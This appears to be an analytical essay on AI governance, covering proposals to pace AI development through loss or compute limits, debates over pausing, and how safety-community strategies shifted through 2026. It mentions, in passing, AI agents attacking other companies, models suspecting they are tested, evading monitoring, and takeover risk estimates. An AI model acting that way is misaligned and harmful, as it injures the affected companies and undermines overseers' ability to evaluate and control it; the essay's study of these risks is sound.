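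Kaplan also sees three drawbacks to a limit on loss, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. First, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, companies could change their training in ways that raise the loss without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some of the recent incidents.

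He would therefore also track the abilities of finished models, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures capture what pretraining loss misses, but they bring back the evaluation difficulties that Pachocki's single number was supposed to avoid.

Comparing losses across companies is a smaller problem. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Two models with a total loss of 700 on the same passage predict it equally well, but if one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the difference. An independent body would still have to choose the test data, because OpenAI's test data come from its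 own private code.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that limiting how low a model's perplexity can go would do some good, but less than other proposals. The paper uses a deliberately silly example to show how easily companies could manipulate the measure. A model that can never write the letter Z assigns zero probability to any word containing one, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

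They worry more about overhang, the unused progress that Karnofsky had feared would build up during a partial pause. Under a loss limit, researchers could keep discovering better algorithms without using them in a large training run. A thief could steal the discoveries, or the company could use them all as soon as the limit rose. Compute reallocation has a similar weakness, because a company could quickly move its chips back to capabilities research.

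### The argument and its objections

The case for pacing assumes that capabilities are growing faster than developers' ability to make models safe, and that researchers would use extra time well. It also assumes that someone can enforce the limits, that careless rivals won't take the lead in the meantime, and that the gain in safety is worth what people lose by waiting.

There is good evidence that safety is falling behind. In 2026 agents attacked other companies, models increasingly suspected they were being tested, and METR found Anthropic's methods far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. It is less certain how much extra time would help. Amodei thinks one or two more years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland does not think researchers are that close to knowing how to align superintelligence.

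Amodei argues that the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that tighter chip controls can protect it. Lifland replies that slowing only American companies is not enough, because the lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks necessary. He estimates that Amodei's own measures would gain much less time than that. A 60- to 90-day waiting period that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's experimental 14-day period, if it continued throughout the acceleration, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from an uncertain model, but the true delays would have to be at least ten times longer to reach the years Lifland thinks necessary.

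Slowing AI development in the US would hurt the American lead less than it first appears, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and fewer advanced methods to steal. A delay of a few months is therefore probably safe. A delay of several years would need China's agreement, because China would have time to rely on its own research. If negotiations failed, Lifland would have the US resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing to China.

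**Enforcement.** Lifland and colleagues think the US government could impose a crude pause today, for instance by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on customers. That would be easy to check but hard to sustain, because it would also stop most safety research. More precise rules need better measurements. Their ideal is a maximum level of risk that independent assessors would enforce, and they give 1% existential risk a month as an example. Even perfect compliance with that limit would allow a yearly risk of

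1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%.

Assessors' measurements of such risks are still far from accurate enough, so limits on inputs such as computing power look more practical for now.

**Lost benefits.** Delaying AI could kill people by delaying cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.7%. Even if advanced AI would immediately prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower that threshold. Someone who thinks the total risk is below 0.7% should reject the delay on these grounds, but few people in the safety community put it that low. Compute reallocation also weakens the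 objection because it leaves companies with more chips to serve patients, scientists and other customers with existing models.

Limits on progress can protect the companies that are already ahead. A 15% cap would leave a company with a million chips 150,000 for capabilities research, and a company with 50,000 chips only 7,500. Amodei presents it as an advantage that developers could pace development together without losing commercial ground. The subscribers who sued would expect him to want roughly that. Regulators could exempt smaller developers, but the limits would have to cover any that caught up. This objection is a good reason to have governments write the rules and publish the companies' figures, but a weaker reason to let every company go faster, since more competitors would also mean more chances for an accident.

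Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has estimated how much political support for safety could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He tentatively put the risk at about 45% at one end of his scale, where perhaps ten people in each company are trying to implement safety measures, and 7% at the other, where governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI down. He later raised the second figure to about 19%, which lowers the relative reduction in risk from 84% to 58%. These estimates are personal judgments, and they cover better safety work as well as slower progress, so they don't show what pacing alone would do. They do suggest that modest domestic measures would capture only part of the available benefit.

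### Were the critics of 2023 right?

Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says this has changed because researchers now have models whose misbehavior they can learn from. His argument is convincing for much of the technical work, since nobody in 2023 could have investigated why a large group of agents had attacked another company.

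The critics' argument is less convincing for governance, and they were wrong to treat the lack of a useful research program as a reason to delay that work. The 2023 letter also called for capable regulators, independent audits and a system for tracking large concentrations of computing power, none of which required a stronger model. More than three years later, over 1,000 employees were asking the government to help build tools for slowing AI, and Larsen and Dean were still working out how companies should count their own chips.

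The critics have a better case against the six-month pause itself. The models companies trained in those months caused no catastrophe, and developers could have made up much of the lost time afterward with the algorithms and chips they had accumulated. Changed circumstances, above all the acceleration of AI research and the incidents of 2026, therefore explain most of the move toward pacing. Fashion may be part of why so many people signed the July letter so quickly, since each public signature made the next less risky. But most company leaders have not adopted the position they rejected in 2023. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and Lifland estimates that the measures Amodei's company has tried so far would delay the most dangerous capabilities by weeks.

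## Whether new levers replaced old ones

Amodei's plan for pacing AI relies on outside evaluators, if-then commitments, chip controls and an eventual agreement with authoritarian governments. The safety community had favored all of these before 2026. People kept the old levers as they added new ones, though they may seem to have switched from one to the next.

### Four patterns

Few levers have been replaced, in the sense that people stopped backing one and backed another instead. Replacement is less common than it looks because most levers compete only for money and attention, and a foundation can pay for chip research and a campaign for a state law in the same year. The clearest case is the end of the advice to do research before advocacy. That advice meant holding back proposals until the strategic picture was clear, which is incompatible with publishing 12 of them, as Muehlhauser did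 in 2023.

Accumulation means that people add a lever and keep the old one. Enthusiasm for chip controls cooled after DeepSeek's success, but the US government tightened them again in November 2026, and the newest pacing proposals need ways to measure compute. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, helps explain why people keep old levers. It compares nine broad plans for getting through the arrival of powerful AI, which differ in how much governments do and how far they centralize development. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all nine, but a bigger American lead over China is worth less in plans that try to preserve a balance of power. People can therefore change their overall plan and still want many of the same things.

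A lever can lose favor and later regain it, as international agreements did. They were in favor at the time of the Bletchley summit in 2023, had lost favor by the Paris summit in 2025, and had regained it by the American talks with China in 2026.

Conversion makes one lever part of another. For example, companies had been writing safety frameworks voluntarily, and California's SB 53 legally required them to publish and follow those frameworks. Someone who looked only at voluntary promises would miss this change.

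A lever can also regain support soon after someone dismisses it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and Oliver Habryka then wrote that "if-then commitments are dead." That November, Amodei asked for a law under which the government would enforce such a commitment.

### Where the effort went

Evidence about how the community divides its people and money is poor. The most systematic study of what specialists wanted was Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Max Räuker and Michael Aird carried out for Open Philanthropy in October and November 2022. They wrote to 229 people they believed knew the field, and 107 (47%) replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals.

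The public announcement leaves out which goals did best or worst. Räuker and Aird put the results in a folder with sharing rules, and readers at first had to ask for access. Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link in July 2023, partly because he had changed his mind about the risks and benefits. Until then, outsiders had to guess the specialists' views from grants and job openings, and such guessing is how informational cascades start.

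The survey asked what people would like others to fund, so even the full ratings would not show where money went. It also came just before ChatGPT's release, and Aird later warned that readers might notice odd omissions. But its list of 53 goals is some evidence that the field was considering many levers at once, even in a year when compute governance was popular.

In the 2026 debate over Anthropic's policy, a reader disputed Habryka's claim that most of the community's resources had gone into evaluations and the commitments attached to them. Habryka put the share at around 60% of talent and funding, but said this was only his impression. He left out safety work inside the AI companies, at least when counting the places that study misalignment.

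Karnofsky replied that evaluations had attracted interest before anyone proposed if-then commitments, had always drawn more resources than them, and had other uses. He also thought most people in AI safety worked on neither. The reader who had objected pointed to research on reducing misalignment, and said that METR and Apollo Research, another testing organization, had moved away at least a year earlier from the strategy Habryka described.

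Beth Barnes, who leads METR, disputed that METR had used up much of the community's talent. She said that only two or three of its staff had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety. Another commenter named 14 people at METR with long histories in the community, and Barnes conceded that she had overstated her claim. She then listed 30 experienced safety researchers who had gone to Anthropic. Habryka agreed that Anthropic and OpenAI had absorbed more talent than METR, but he cared more about people who could start organizations or speak to the public, and her count left most of them out.

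These replies make 60% look too high for the whole field, though nobody offered a better figure. Even a correct figure would not show that other work shrank. Suppose the community's total effort triples while a new lever grows from nothing to 60% of it. Everything else then receives

0.4 × 3 = 1.2 times

as much effort as before. The older work shrinks only if the total grows less than 2.5-fold.

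A February 2026 poll has a similar problem. It surveyed attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, and 59 of them let the organizers publish their answers. Asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, they favored advocacy, policy, pressure on companies and US-China relations. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Respondents also leaned slightly toward spending less on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, long the community's central fear.

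Respondents may still have been worried about misalignment. The question was about the next dollar, and someone who thinks a problem is serious but already well funded may want that dollar to go elsewhere. Nearly all of the lean away from misalignment spending came from respondents who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner wanted more of that spending.

One critic guessed that the people invited represented only about 30% of the thinking in the field. He also complained that the organizers had asked attendees to read memos by prominent members, some of which promoted preventing people from using AI to seize power, the cause that then did best in the poll. If he was right, the results partly reflected which ideas were in fashion. The organizers answered that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most visible, and that many attendees had probably filled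 in the poll before reading them.

### Advice to job-seekers and grant applicants

In career advice for newcomers written in about 2017, Brundage already discussed two levers of the 2020s, advocacy and state government, but gave them lower priority. He ranked research above advocacy, though he thought advocacy might eventually become critical. He saw most state government jobs as a way to gain experience, except in prominent states such as California that might set an example for others. He estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems, and his nearly complete list of places to study them had eight entries, including DeepMind and OpenAI.

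In 2021, Muehlhauser was still telling people to build credibility for a later period of crucial decisions. By contrast, *Ryan Greenblatt's quick takes* more recently urged people to consider jobs at advocacy groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Greenblatt also suggested two child-safety organizations, Fairplay and Common Sense, and recommended Fairplay mainly for experience and connections. He called the post "an attempt to make this type of work higher status."

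That remark is unusually frank about how a field directs its members. Greenblatt may have had good reasons for wanting more advocates, but a reader who applied because the work had become respectable would be following fashion. The three pieces of advice come from individuals addressing different audiences, and none shows how many people followed it.

Funders' calls for proposals are slightly better evidence because they offer money. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals to improve capability evaluations because evaluations were not on track to do what people expected of them. It expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million. Disappointment with a lever can therefore lead funders to offer more money for it, at least for a while. The call shows what the foundation was willing to fund, but not how much it eventually spent or what it turned down to do so.

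### Explanations from participants

In early 2025 Alex Lintz, who works on AI strategy, argued that recent developments had made many governance plans obsolete. He cited shorter forecasts of when AGI would arrive, Trump's return to office, reasoning models such as o1, DeepSeek's success, enormous spending on data centers, companies' growing use of unreleased models, and the near absence of extinction risk from news coverage. He expected less than before from European regulation, a national version of SB 1047, and any international agreement not designed with Trump in mind. He recommended communicating with the public, building a mass movement, developing contacts in the new administration, and taking jobs at leading AI companies.

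Some of those circumstances have since changed again. Lintz gave the Democrats about a 20% chance of winning the Senate in 2026, and they won it along with the House.

Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025) looked at the community's methods as well as at events. In 2023, politicians such as the British prime minister Rishi Sunak knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed briefings from experts, who could explain the technology and its dangers together. Two years later, politicians thought they understood AI, and anyone could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

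Advocates then needed ordinary political strength, and Leicht thought they had little. Voters told pollsters they supported safety rules but ranked other issues far higher. Republicans associated the rules with Democrats, who did little to defend them. The proposals were also too expensive and politically risky to pass quietly with support from both parties. He traced the weak public support partly to an early decision by effective altruists to persuade elites rather than the public.

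In the third account, written in early 2026, a member of the community described the plan as he had understood it in mid-2024. Voluntary commitments and agreed red lines would give developers time to build AI systems that could do useful research, and to develop methods good enough to keep those systems under control. People would then use the systems to solve the remaining technical and policy problems, though hardly anyone had worked out how. The plan assumed that a halt was unachievable, but that politicians and companies would accept a pause once the danger was clear.

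He thought that many of the policy plans had failed in ways that made him look naive, that AI had advanced about as fast as the more aggressive forecasts, that some ambitious technical research had not paid off, and that the community had gone "all-in" on Anthropic and lost its independence. He still did not think the community had lost, partly because practical alignment work was going better than he had expected.

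A commenter objected that this had been the plan only of the circle around Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety in Berkeley. Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong, had spent much of its effort keeping other plans going, the commenter added. The objection applies to most accounts of what "the community" wanted. When one well-connected circle changes its plan, outsiders may think the whole field has done so, even if people elsewhere have not changed theirs.

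The table sorts the main reasons by the premise that failed.

| Reason for the shift | Who gave it | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile administration took office | Lintz, Leicht | Changed circumstances, with some learning |
| Reasoning models arrived | Lintz | Changed circumstances |
| AGI seemed closer | Lintz | Learning, possibly with some fashion |
| Politicians stopped wanting neutral briefings | Leicht | Changed circumstances |
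| Elite persuasion had left little public support | Leicht | Learning |
| Voluntary commitments did not buy time | The 2024 plan's reviewer | Learning |
| The community relied too much on Anthropic | The 2024 plan's reviewer | Learning, after a possible fashion |

Nobody in these accounts says outright that people followed the crowd, though Lintz comes closest. He argued for shorter forecasts partly because of surprising test results and partly because nearly everyone he knew had shortened theirs, and he acknowledged that this might be groupthink.

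### Events, or mistakes that critics foresaw?

People whose plans fail have a reason to blame events, since nobody expects them to have predicted everything. One participant in the debate over Anthropic's policy wrote that the world had "mostly underperformed" their hopes for government action, but those hopes may have been too high from the start. The best way to tell is to look for warnings dated before the plans failed.

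In 2023, Campos warned about voluntary commitments, citing rivalry between companies. The same year, another critic of METR's proposal objected that evaluations could show that a model was dangerous but not that it was safe, so a promise tied to test results would cover only the risks that developers noticed. Supporters who now blame the race between companies are describing a problem that Campos had already raised.

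The 2024 election is a harder case because it changed the circumstances but also exposed an existing weakness in people's plans. Nobody knew who would win, and a friendly administration gave way to a hostile one. But Lintz thought that many people in AI governance had planned around another Democratic administration, or had simply assumed there would be one. Those plans needed the policies to survive a change of party. Karnofsky had seen this danger in 2023, when he warned against relying on executive orders.

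The arrival of reasoning models passes the test better, since even Hooker did not foresee how much they would matter.

Critics are prone to hindsight too. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Habryka calling the old policy "obviously unworkable", but it was not obvious to the many capable people who built careers around it. Habryka also claims to have expected so little political interest in slowing AI. That may be true, but a remembered forecast is much weaker evidence than a published one like Campos's. Barnes was more cautious about her own memory. She believed METR's purpose had stayed broadly the same, but said she wouldn't be surprised if she had once put more emphasis on conditional commitments.

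Leicht's essay makes predictions that others can check. He saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026 or 2028, and he warned advocates that victories in state legislatures could damage their reputation for little gain. By December 2026, Democrats were leading all three serious federal proposals, and safety groups had won laws in California and New York that Congress was under pressure to preserve. Leicht also allowed that an accident might change the politics, but feared that the first serious one would be a catastrophe. The rogue-agent incidents of 2026 alarmed officials but were not catastrophes.
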